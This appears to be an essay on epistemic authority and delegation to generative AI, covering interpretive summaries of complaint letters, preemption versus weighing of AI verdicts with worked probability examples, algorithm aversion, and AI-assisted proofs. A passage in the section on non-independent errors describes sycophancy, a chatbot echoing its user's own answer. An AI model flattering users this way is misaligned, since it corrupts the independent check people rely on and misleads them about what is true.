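# Epistemic Authority and Delegation in the Use of Generative AI

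## What it means to hand over an interpretation

Epistemic authority is the standing a source has with someone who has good reason to rank its judgement on a matter above their own. A patient may grant it to a doctor, or an apprentice to a master. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have asked chatbots the kinds of question they used to bring to such advisers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), which companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. Some of the questions have answers that anyone could look up. Others call for interpretation, which means deciding what a text, a body of material or a situation means when looking up a fact does not settle it.

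Suppose the manager of a furniture shop has 200 handwritten letters of complaint and no time to read them. She could ask a chatbot to transcribe them, or to sort them into categories she has already chosen, such as late delivery, damaged goods, rude staff and billing. She could also ask it to propose the categories, or to tell her what her customers are really unhappy about. In each case she delegates a task by uploading the same files and typing a sentence, but what she hands over differs a good deal.

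Transcribing is organisational labour, as are sorting, formatting, retrieving and similar work done under criteria the user has set. Judgement is choosing the criteria, weighing what matters and reaching the verdict. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for learning. It treats handing over retrieval and formatting as doing a student little harm, and handing over the construction and evaluation of an argument as doing her a great deal. Its hypothetical example is a graduate student whose AI-drafted review article reads fluently, but who struggles to defend its main claim when asked. A manager who takes a ready-made verdict on her letters into a board meeting could struggle in the same way.

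### Trusting a source and using one

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) ties such authority to a person's favourable relation to "epistemic goods" such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. A person can have more authority on some matters than on others. The manager may think her head of deliveries knows better than she does why the vans run late, but that she knows better which complaints threaten the business. Deference is believing or doing something because a source says so. She can defer partly, by adding the other person's opinion to her own reasons, or wholly, by letting it replace them. Philosophers call this replacement preemption.

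Relying on something is a weaker relation than trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the philosopher Annette Baier's account, in which someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies on them can only be disappointed. A manager who weighs parcels on a faulty scale may have a grievance against its maker, but the scale has not betrayed her as a lying employee would.

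*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts the trust patients place in clinicians, which rests on training and experience, with trust in a technology, which rests on its design and calibration and on the user's confidence that it works. A chatbot is hard to place in either category because it is a technology that converses like an adviser. The paper suggests that a chatbot's humanlike wording encourages people to rely on the text without checking the facts behind it.

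### How a chatbot produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes this as drawing the next token *w*ₜ₊₁ from a distribution *P*(· | *c*ₜ), where *c*ₜ = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) is the context. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model to predict human writing and then tune it with feedback on its answers. Many chatbots also search documents, run programs or generate intermediate working before they answer, and the results become part of the context for later tokens.

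A model trained this way can write smooth prose about letters it has misclassified as easily as about letters it has classified well. Among people, fluency tends to go with familiarity and competence, so listeners treat it as a sign of accuracy, and they treat confidence the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock-trial study in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. These habits mislead people when they apply them to an LLM, because its prose is polished however well it has read the letters. Even so, on questions with checkable answers, such as a calculation or a piece of code, current models are often more reliable than the people who consult them. But people know this from tests and track records, and the manager has neither for her question about what her customers are really unhappy about.

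### Where sorting becomes judgement

Transcription gives her the least trouble, because she can check any transcript against its letter and see whether a word is wrong. Sorting the letters into her own categories seems almost as safe when each letter makes one complaint, but some make several. One customer writes that the sofa came late and scratched, and that the driver swore when she pointed this out. If each letter gets only one category, someone or something has to decide what this letter is mainly about, because the list of categories doesn't settle it.

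Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *When Models Disagree* by giving four LLMs 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what food shops must stock in order to accept food-assistance benefits. The models averaged between 93 and 96 per cent accuracy on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, judged against a sample of 150 that the researchers had labelled. When the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on 1.4 per cent of comments, even after the researchers had grouped labels with similar meanings. They gave three or four different readings on 78.3 per cent.

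The researchers also supplied 17 categories that experts had drawn up in an earlier study of the same comments. Full agreement rose to 29.9 per cent, and the share with three or four different readings fell to 12.4 per cent. Accuracy on the main argument still ranged from 41 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. So a manager who fixes her categories in advance removes much of the judgement from the task, but not all of it. The study did not give the same task to a panel of human readers, who might well also disagree when asked for a label of one or two words. If they did, that would support the point about the task. Without that comparison, it would be unfair to read the 1.4 per cent as a defect peculiar to machines.

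If she asks the chatbot to propose the categories, she hands over the criteria themselves. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested something very close to this. They put the same 100 customer-feedback records to eight leading models, asking each of three questions ten times, and measured how far the list of themes changed between runs. Their measure, theme churn, is

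1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂),

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers and *M* is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with two in common score 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The steadiest model to return enough valid answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 0.616. More than half of its themes, in other words, changed from one run to the next with nothing changed in the records or the question.

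The exact figure depends on how similar two theme names must be to count as the same. In a repeat of the test with Fable 5, churn was 0.552 under the main rule, 0.357 under the loosest and 0.812 under the strictest. Even under the loosest rule, the manager's report might have had different headings if she had asked on Tuesday instead of Monday.

Fixing the categories beforehand made the answers more stable here too, but it moved the judgement to the person or system that drew them up. With the same model and 1,000 records, churn fell from 0.765 to 0.104 when the system used stored themes and earlier assignments of records to them. Bagal and colleagues note that they measured stability, not correctness, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer. They add that rebuilding the stored themes could bring the instability back.

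What customers are *really* unhappy about is a different kind of question. Perhaps 90 letters mention late delivery, but the angriest 30 complain that nobody answered the telephone. To call unanswered calls the real problem, someone has to weigh anger against frequency and guess whether the customers who wrote resemble those who left without writing. The manager could confirm that every quotation in the chatbot's answer is accurate without checking either of those judgments.

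Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, uses "interpretive appearance" to describe cases where a text has the form of a finished interpretation but no public record shows how the materials and counterevidence shaped the judgement. Jing's example is a historical report whose citations are all genuine and whose page references are all correct, but whose central causal claim repeats an earlier scholar's without addressing the contrary evidence in the primary sources. The report passes the factual checks, which Jing considers necessary but not sufficient. The argument is conceptual and leaves open how often AI-written reports fail in this way.

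### How a summary settles the framing

Framing is the categories, emphasis and wording through which someone presents material. The manager may receive a framing without ever asking for one. She types "summarise these letters" and reads that customers are frustrated with communication around deliveries. The main complaint could have been presented as lateness instead of communication, and "frustrated" may be too mild for what customers wrote. Nothing in the summary marks these as choices, and she would have to read a fair number of the letters to notice them.

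Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much the order of summary and reviews matters. In their preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading the product description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading four actual reviews. Half saw the summary first and half the reviews first. The researchers had edited Amazon's own summaries by hand to make favourable and unfavourable versions. On average, a summary shifted people's attitudes 0.64 points in its direction on a five-point scale. Summaries had much more effect before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Where the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

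Participants also seemed to underrate the summaries' influence. In about 28 per cent of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their ratings more, and the reverse happened in about 5 per cent. This analysis was exploratory, and the inference is a little loose, since a person can be swayed more by one source and reasonably find another more helpful. The edited summaries were also more one-sided than real ones tend to be. Still, the reviews could correct a first impression because people read them, which takes only a minute for four reviews. The manager used a chatbot because she did not have time to read 200 letters, so the letters could not correct her impression in the same way.

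Summaries can also shift the tone of their source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly one summary in five differed in sentiment from the original text, and that with product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, all long superseded, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

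*JudgmentLens* (2026), a paper about an AI system for reading court judgments, argues that saving people interpretive work also makes it easier for them to accept an interpretation without engaging with its basis. Keeping a person "in the loop" achieves little if challenging the system takes too much effort. Readers need to be able to skip the explanation, go back to the source, look at other evidence and reach their own conclusion. For the manager, this might mean a summary that links each claim to the letters behind it and lists the letters that fit none of its headings. Without such support, she may fall into what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny.

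### Who answers for the verdict

Suppose she adopts it, and the company spends its budget on a new call centre while the vans keep arriving late. Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision, and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) divides it into six parts: someone responsible, a claim or decision, an expected action, a standard, an audience owed reasons, and a consequence if the responsible person falls short. The instruction "Staff should verify AI outputs" states an action but only vaguely identifies who is responsible, and it includes no standard for the verification and no consequence for skipping it.

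Such phrasing is common. Poudyal examined 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in higher education and found AI named as an actor more often than students, teachers or institutions. Only one sentence explicitly linked AI with accountability, and it stated that AI is not accountable. Titles and abstracts are short, so the full articles may be more precise. The manager's situation is similar. The chatbot did much of the interpreting and will generate a justification whenever she asks for one, but the board will put its questions to her.

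### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that handing judgement to an LLM is a problem whatever the task. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and hold that an LLM has only a textual substitute for each. Training rewards text that fits the patterns of human writing, they say, and nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the user feels they know something without having judged it. On their account, accurate answers do not solve the problem, because the harm is in skipping the evaluation. Document search and other tools are at best a partial remedy.

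One reply is that people have always relied on sources they cannot check. Jäger opens his chapter by quoting C. S. Lewis: "Ninety-nine per cent of the things you believe are believed on authority." *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification, where one can inspect a proof or a transparent piece of evidence directly, from testimony, where one has to rely on a source and so consider its expertise and incentives. The manager already relies largely on testimony, including from her accountant and her head of deliveries. A source also does not need to have beliefs to deserve reliance. According to a review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in a basic sense, since a person can reasonably judge that following them will serve her better than working the matter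 out alone.

This seems enough to defeat the idea that relying on a system without beliefs is always a mistake. The claim that LLMs do no genuine reasoning is also hard to reconcile with how well current models do on problems whose solutions others can check. But we trust thermometers because they have been compared with other thermometers, so the reply applies to LLMs only where a similar comparison is possible. It is possible for transcription and mostly possible for sorting, since the manager can do 20 letters herself and see how often the chatbot agrees. To test a verdict about what customers really want, she would have to fix the telephone line, wait some months and see whether the complaints fell. Few managers will run that test, and until someone does, she has to rely mostly on how plausible the verdict is. The same is true when she hires a consultant who presents polished slides,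 except that she can ask him which letters he read and decline to hire him again.

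## The proposal that some AI systems deserve deference

Some users have more to go on than the manager of the furniture shop, who can judge the chatbot's verdict by little besides how plausible it sounds. For example, a trainee doctor might read X-rays of wrists alongside an image-reading system that hospitals have tested on thousands of wrists, knowing that it spots fractures more reliably than she does. Some philosophers hold that a person in her position should let the better judge's verdict replace her own reasons entirely. This replacement is called preemption. These philosophers had human judges in mind, and whether their view also applies to machines is a newer question.

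### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's ruling on how to act should replace the considerations behind it. For example, two neighbours who cannot agree about a fence might ask an arbitrator to decide. The arbitrator hears both sides and rules. If one neighbour then weighs the ruling alongside the considerations it was based on, he counts them twice, and the quarrel starts again. On Raz's account, an authority earns this deference when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following its directives than by acting on their own assessment.

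Linda Zagzebski applied the account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Suppose the trainee has good grounds to think that she will reach the truth more often by believing what a senior radiologist believes than by working it out herself. The radiologist's belief then gives her a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter. She does not have to forget those reasons, and she can keep studying the image to learn from it, but she no longer bases her belief that the wrist is broken on what she sees there.

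*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces the main argument for preemption, which is based on track records, to both Raz and Zagzebski. If a source reliably outperforms someone, that person does best by agreeing with it every time. Any compromise, such as splitting the difference, will sometimes lead her to disagree with the source when it is usually right. The argument is strongest for people who have no view of their own, or whose reasons support different conclusions.

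### Extending the idea to machines

The usual definition of an epistemic authority seems to exclude machines. It describes someone who knows more about a subject than the listener and passes on some of that knowledge by telling. Knowing normally requires beliefs, and on most accounts telling requires an intention to inform. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) presumes for now that AI systems have neither, while noting that some philosophers disagree.

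Rico Hauswald took up the problem in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald saw three solutions: deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition. Hauswald chose the third. Under the revised definition, someone defers to an LLM when she takes its outputs as signs of what is true that are strong enough for her to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

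This allows for artificial epistemic authorities, but it does not yet imply that their verdicts should preempt the user's own reasons, since a verdict can be a strong enough sign to act on and still be one sign among several. Lange calls the further step "AI Preemptionism", the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's reasons instead of adding to them. Lange sees why this might appeal even more for machines than for people, since some systems in narrow fields do not tire, give reproducible answers and have no career interests.

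Bell doubts that redefining the terms achieves much, because the trainee can accept that the system is an "authority" in some revised sense and still not know when to follow it. Bell proposes that she treat it *as if* it were a human adviser and ask which features of human advisers carry over, as a tested record does and an intention to help her does not. Bell seems right about where the difficulty lies, since the patient is affected by when the trainee follows the system, while the definition of "authority" matters mostly to philosophers.

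### Weighing the machine's verdict with everything else

Lange sets out AI Preemptionism in order to reject it. In its place Lange puts a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her others. It comes with a rule. The trainee should defer by default, but hold back or think again in four kinds of case:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, such as a child's wrist when the tests covered only adults.
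- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the patient's account of an old break.

A defender of preemption could accept much of this. If nobody has tested the system on children, it has no track record on children's wrists, and a preemptionist would not call it an authority on them either. The first three conditions are largely about whether the system deserves to be treated as an authority on the question at hand. The two views disagree about the fourth, which lets the trainee use what she knows about the wrist itself against a system that does deserve to be treated as an authority. In every other case, Lange's rule requires her to defer, as preemption would.

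So how much is the fourth condition worth? Suppose that the trainee is right about 60 per cent of images and the system about 90 per cent. Half the images show a fracture, and both do equally well on broken and unbroken wrists. Their errors are also independent, which means that learning she got an image wrong gives no clue about whether the system did. The chance that the system is right when the two disagree is

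(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

When they agree, the shared answer is right with probability 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93 per cent. Weighing her own view therefore raises her confidence in the system's answer from 90 per cent to 93 when they agree and lowers it to 86 when they differ, but it never changes which answer she accepts. She is right on about 90 images in 100 whether she weighs her own view or simply defers. If she gave both views equal weight and tossed a coin whenever they differed, she would be right on about 75.

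The track-record argument is aimed at the coin-tosser, and it is a good argument against her. It is less effective against a trainee who weighs the two opinions correctly, because she gives her own too little weight to overturn the system's. Keeping her own opinion also helps her. She and the system disagree on 42 of every 100 images, and those 42 include 6 of the system's 10 errors, so she could order a second scan for those patients. If she had discarded her opinion, she would not know which patients to pick.

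The verdict changes only when she can tell some questions from others. Say that on a fifth of the images she is 99 per cent reliable, perhaps because she examined those patients herself, and that she can recognise these cases. (Her overall 60 per cent then means that she is right about half the time on the rest.) If she follows her own judgement on that fifth and the system elsewhere, her accuracy is

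0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.918,

or about 92 per cent. That is two points better than deferring every time, which over 1,000 patients means 18 fewer mistakes.

This depends on whether she can actually recognise the exceptions. If she feels just as sure about some fifth of the images but is right about only 80 per cent of them, overruling the system lowers her overall accuracy to 88 per cent, below what she would achieve by deferring. To gain from overruling it, she must be right about more than 90 per cent of those images, which is the system's own accuracy. The case for preemption is therefore strong for people who overestimate their accuracy on the exceptions, but weak for people who know when they are more accurate than the system.

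Such self-knowledge also goes out of date. Lange's paper cites the 2024 AI Index's finding that AI still struggled with complex reasoning and competition-level mathematics. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A mathematics teacher who had good evidence in 2024 for overruling chatbots on competition problems would have been less accurate if she had kept doing so.

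### When the errors are not independent

People and AI systems often get the same things wrong. A hairline crack may be too faint for either the trainee or the system to detect, and a chatbot may repeat a myth that its user learned at school. The table compares the case in which the trainee's and the system's errors are independent with the extreme case in which the system misreads only images that the trainee also misreads.

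| Out of 100 images | Independent errors | System errs only where she does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 60 |
| Only the system right | 36 | 30 |
| Only the trainee right | 6 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |

In the extreme case, where she makes every error the system makes, the system is right every time they disagree, so she has even less reason to overrule it. But agreement should then make her less confident, because the shared answer is right in only 60 of 70 cases, or 86 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent she would have assumed without looking at the image. At the other extreme, where their errors overlap as little as possible, the system is still right in 40 of 50 disagreements. Whatever the pattern of errors, it does not make sense for her to overrule the system every time they disagree.

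A chatbot can also create shared errors by agreeing with its user. Bell lists this tendency, known as sycophancy, among the factors that affect whether relying on LLMs is justified. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides from the University of Stuttgart, makes avoiding it a condition of credible AI advice. If the trainee types in her own answer first, and the system simply repeats it in a fifth of cases, the system's accuracy falls to 84 per cent. Its answer is now right 83 per cent of the time when it agrees with hers and still right 86 per cent of the time when it disagrees, so she should be slightly less sure of its answer when they agree.

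If she looks at the system's answer first, it influences her instead, and the view she calls her own may be partly the system's. The shoppers who read an AI summary before the reviews had this problem. To keep her errors independent of the system's, she has to write down her own reading before she sees its answer.

The same reasoning applies to second opinions from other AI systems. When two independent systems, each 90 per cent accurate, agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90 per cent. Companies train many LLMs on overlapping text, so the figure for two chatbots is probably somewhere in between, and a user who gets the same answer from both can't easily tell where.

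### Hidden reasoning and missing warnings

Lange's case against full preemption rests on three older objections that Lange thinks AI makes worse. One is that an authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. A layperson can often tell when a human expert has missed something, but users of an opaque system with an excellent record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and so come to treat it as infallible. The trainee would then leave the patient's old break out of the diagnosis, assuming the system had already factored it in.

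A defender of opaque systems can answer that a record of accuracy is enough. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies us in believing the next prediction is true or close to it, even though nobody can follow in detail how the system reached it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, part of an exchange with the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, Peters (2024) likewise argues that trust in AI-based science does not need full transparency.

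I think the reply works for cases like those already tested, such as another protein of a familiar kind or another adult wrist. It is weaker for unusual cases, because a record describes performance only on the cases that people tested. A doctor who can see which features drove a diagnosis may notice that one of them is a shadow from a plaster cast, which she could not learn from a percentage alone. She can still have reason to defer to an opaque system, but it is harder for her to tell when that reason no longer applies.

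The next objection is entrenchment, since, as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey pointed out, preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. If someone raised to trust a cult leader lets his word replace her own reasons, she gives up the reasons that might have exposed him. Lange thinks machines could trap people less visibly, because they can also shape what a person reads and so what she believes. The total-evidence view has this problem too. If the same system supplies both the verdict and most of the other evidence, a person who weighs them together is still deferring to that system. An outside check helps, such as testing the system on X-rays for which the hospital already knows the answers.

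Lange adds that human experts give warning signs when they are out of their depth, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or departing from accepted methods, whereas machines show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. This fits an image classifier better than a chatbot. Chatbots often express doubt, and users can ask one the same question ten times, which few human experts would tolerate, to see whether the answer changes, as the themes in the customer-feedback records did. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time, and its expressions of doubt are useful only if they are more frequent when it is mistaken.

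The third objection is that a person who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis depends on the system without understanding the case, and over the years she may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Lange argues that weighing keeps her in practice. The arithmetic partly supports this, since the two points she gained came entirely from the fifth of the images on which she was excellent. If she loses that skill after years of deferring, she falls back to 90 per cent. But weighing also requires her to read every image to find out which ones belong to that fifth, and the hospital may have bought the system to save her that work.

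Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify for deference, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice problems. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Other critics would withhold authority even from an accurate system. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however well they predict. On their view, the combination of a person and a system she has properly made her own can become an expert, and questions about trust and the duty to defer should be about this hybrid. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, in *New Publication*, summarises their result as allowing AI at most a weak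 authority in certain contexts.

One reply is that expertise differs from authority. Lange treats expertise as a threshold that puts someone above most of the community, and authority as a relation between two parties. The system could therefore be the better judge for this trainee without being an expert. If all she wants is a true answer about the wrist, a 90 per cent chance of getting one is just as good whether or not the answer comes from understanding.

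Understanding matters when something odd turns up. A radiologist who knows how an X-ray machine works can tell that a strange white band comes from a bad setting and not from the bone. Someone who defers to her benefits from that knowledge in cases no test anticipated. This is a reason to prefer a source that understands, other things being equal, but not a reason to prefer a worse judge. Recent mathematics also weakens the premise that AI systems show no intellectual abilities.

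Mizrahi has two arguments against granting LLMs authority. The first uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, talk produced without concern for whether it is true. If LLMs are bullshit machines, Mizrahi argues, they do not deserve the epistemic respect we owe to authorities. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in January 2026, asking in the title why there should not be *reliable* "bullshit machines". The question is a good one, since a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for truth. In *Output first*, Wyatt would drop Frankfurt's definition for LLMs and assess them by the quality of their output. The charge of bullshit then becomes a claim about error rates, which will be true of some systems on some subjects and false of others.

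Mizrahi's second argument is that LLMs cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) similarly holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a claim about belief. If the makers of the X-ray system disclaimed all responsibility for it tomorrow, the hospital's test results would not change, and the trainee would have the same evidence that the next reading is right.

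She would have lost other things, however. Nobody would be obliged to correct the system if it got worse, and an injured patient would have one fewer party to pursue. A speaker who will suffer for being wrong also has a motive to be careful, which gives listeners some reason to trust her. Testing a source gives them better evidence, but when they cannot test it, as with the manager's question about her customers, the adviser's stake in being right may be among the best evidence they have. The person who uses the system remains answerable in any case. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that outsourcing research to AI does not diminish a researcher's responsibility for mistakes in the final product, though she may sometimes share it with the designers.

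### Moral and interpretive questions

Many people would take a doctor's word about their wrist but would find it strange to take anyone's word that they ought to forgive their brother. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains part of the difference by separating deference from inspiration. If Sonja believes it is raining because Rahij tells her so, she defers to him, and her knowledge depends on his being trustworthy. If he points at the window instead, he inspires her to look, and her knowledge no longer depends on his trustworthiness because she sees the rain herself.

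Landes and colleagues argue that AI moral advisers should inspire users, and they favour "Socratic" advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do. Someone who follows moral advice without understanding the reasons for it may do the right thing, but her motives are no better than before, and if she loses access to the adviser she will act no better than she used to. She may even get worse through lack of practice, as people who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. Losing that skill matters little to someone who always has navigation available, but they think that moral skills are valuable in themselves and that no gain elsewhere makes up for losing them.

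The argument assumes that the user wants to become a better person, or ought to. Often she mainly wants to avoid doing harm. A woman choosing a charity may need to know which one saves more lives per pound, and she can defer on that because it is a factual question. Whether she should favour her own country's poor over poorer people further away is a moral question, for which inspiration seems more fitting than deference. But if she has noticed that she is always unfair to her brother when she is angry, and that a particular friend has been right about him before, it would be wise to take the friend's word at those times. So deference on moral matters is not always a mistake, though she still defers because of a kind of track record.

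Most moral and interpretive questions lack such a record. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, a paper from 2025, describes a general tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing things on that authority. The tension is mild for X-rays, because the trainee judges the system by its test results, which she can understand without being good at reading X-rays. The manager has no such results, and will probably judge the chatbot's reading of her letters by whether it seems right to her. But then she is relying on her own judgement, and it makes little sense to say that the chatbot's verdict has replaced it.

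The calculation also needed a right answer that did not depend on who was asking. But the right reading of the letters depends partly on what the manager wants to know. The main problem may be unanswered calls if she is deciding whom to hire, or late vans if she is renegotiating the delivery contract. A source could know far more than she does about customers and still not settle which problem is the main one for her. Sometimes she wants understanding, which Jäger also counts among epistemic goods, and a one-line answer can give her a true belief about her customers without it.

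The proposal could still apply to some kinds of interpretation. An interpretation resembles the X-ray more closely when people can openly see whether it was wrong. A translation of a contract can turn out to be wrong in ways everyone accepts, and a lawyer who predicts how courts will read a clause builds a record of correct and incorrect predictions. Some judges now ask chatbots what a word ordinarily means, which assumes that the question has an answer a machine could get right.

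Users can still take inspiration from the other systems, even if nobody should trust them. Landes and colleagues imagine two scientists, Rahij and Sonja, who often jokingly accuse each other of botching the statistics in a new paper. One day the joke prompts Sonja to reconsider her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes 2025) applies this example to chatbots and to things a user can check for herself, such as a reading of a painting. If the chatbot suggests that the figure in the corner is turning away in shame, she can look again and see whether the painting supports this. This view is close to the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's claim that the use of LLMs must remain tool use, but it allows the tool to supply the idea.

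### Proofs that need no trusted author

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that solves a decades-old problem about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to connect a group of towns. Computer scientists had long known a randomised method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but the best known method without randomness was very slightly slower. The paper closes this gap. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument carefully, and afterwards simplified and clarified it.

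The three specialists did not defer to the model, although it gave them the main ideas. They treated its output as a candidate and accepted it once they could see for themselves that each step followed. The proof's validity did not depend on whether the model understood graphs, cared about truth or could take responsibility. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people can verify work they could not have produced. Readers who do not check the argument themselves rely on the word of named specialists, which is ordinary human testimony.

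A machine-checked proof reduces even that reliance. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, regardless of the author's reputation. Aaronson describes two proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November, both settling a well-known conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation, and both with Lean versions. He accepts the result, though he admits he understands little of the techniques so far. The result raised his confidence in a related conjecture, that P is not equal to NP, from 95 per cent to 96.

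Readers must still trust that the checking program works and that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in English, which someone has to confirm by reading both. Who writes the formal version matters much less. For *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a paper on splitting a network in two by removing links with the least total weight, the author used Claude Opus 5.5 to write most of the Lean formalisation and GPT-6 Astra to review it. The checker would reject a faulty proof step even if both models missed the error, but it would not detect a shared misunderstanding of what the theorem was supposed to say. The paper also records which ideas came from the author and which from the AI so that readers can assign credit, though they do not need this information to judge the proof.

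Philosophers have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean for most of what they write. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that expert human authorship is evidence of quality in philosophy, in a way it is not for a machine-checked proof. A reader can check a philosophical argument line by line and still be unsure whether it has missed the strongest objection, so it helps to know that someone who has spent twenty years on the subject chose the words. Authorship also matters for a report on 200 letters of complaint, because its reader has to rely on the person or AI system that chose the quotations.

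## Choosing between a chatbot and a human adviser

People who want advice can rarely check it as a specialist could. For example, a tenant's landlord might have said a dog was fine when she moved in, but now be threatening to evict her under a "no pets" clause. She could pay a lawyer, call a friend or ask a chatbot, but she has to choose before she knows which would give the best answer. She then has to decide whether to act on the answer she gets. Psychologists were studying choices like these long before chatbots could give legal advice, mostly by offering people forecasts from statistical formulas.

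### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a human forecaster and an algorithm, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. People who had watched the algorithm at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

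Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. They did so when estimating something from a picture and when forecasting which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point out that others have cited the work as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. Someone can expect a lot from an algorithm and still drop it after seeing its first mistake. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate rather than another person's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm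 less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not shift at all.

Is it unreasonable to drop a machine after one mistake? Suppose the tenant thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is wrong 40 per cent of the time. After one wrong answer, the probability that she has a good adviser is

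(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2.

Her confidence should fall from 50 per cent to 20, whether the adviser is a lawyer or a machine. To lower it further for the machine, she needs some reason to think its mistakes are better evidence of how it will perform in future than a lawyer's are. She might believe that a formula will repeat its error while a person will learn. This is sometimes true, but it is a weak reason for someone who has just watched the formula outperform the person, and weaker still when the machine is a chatbot, because companies keep replacing the models behind chatbots.

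### The words and the name on them

People react both to the wording of an answer and to whether it is labelled as coming from a chatbot or a person. Several experiments separate these effects by hiding or swapping the labels.

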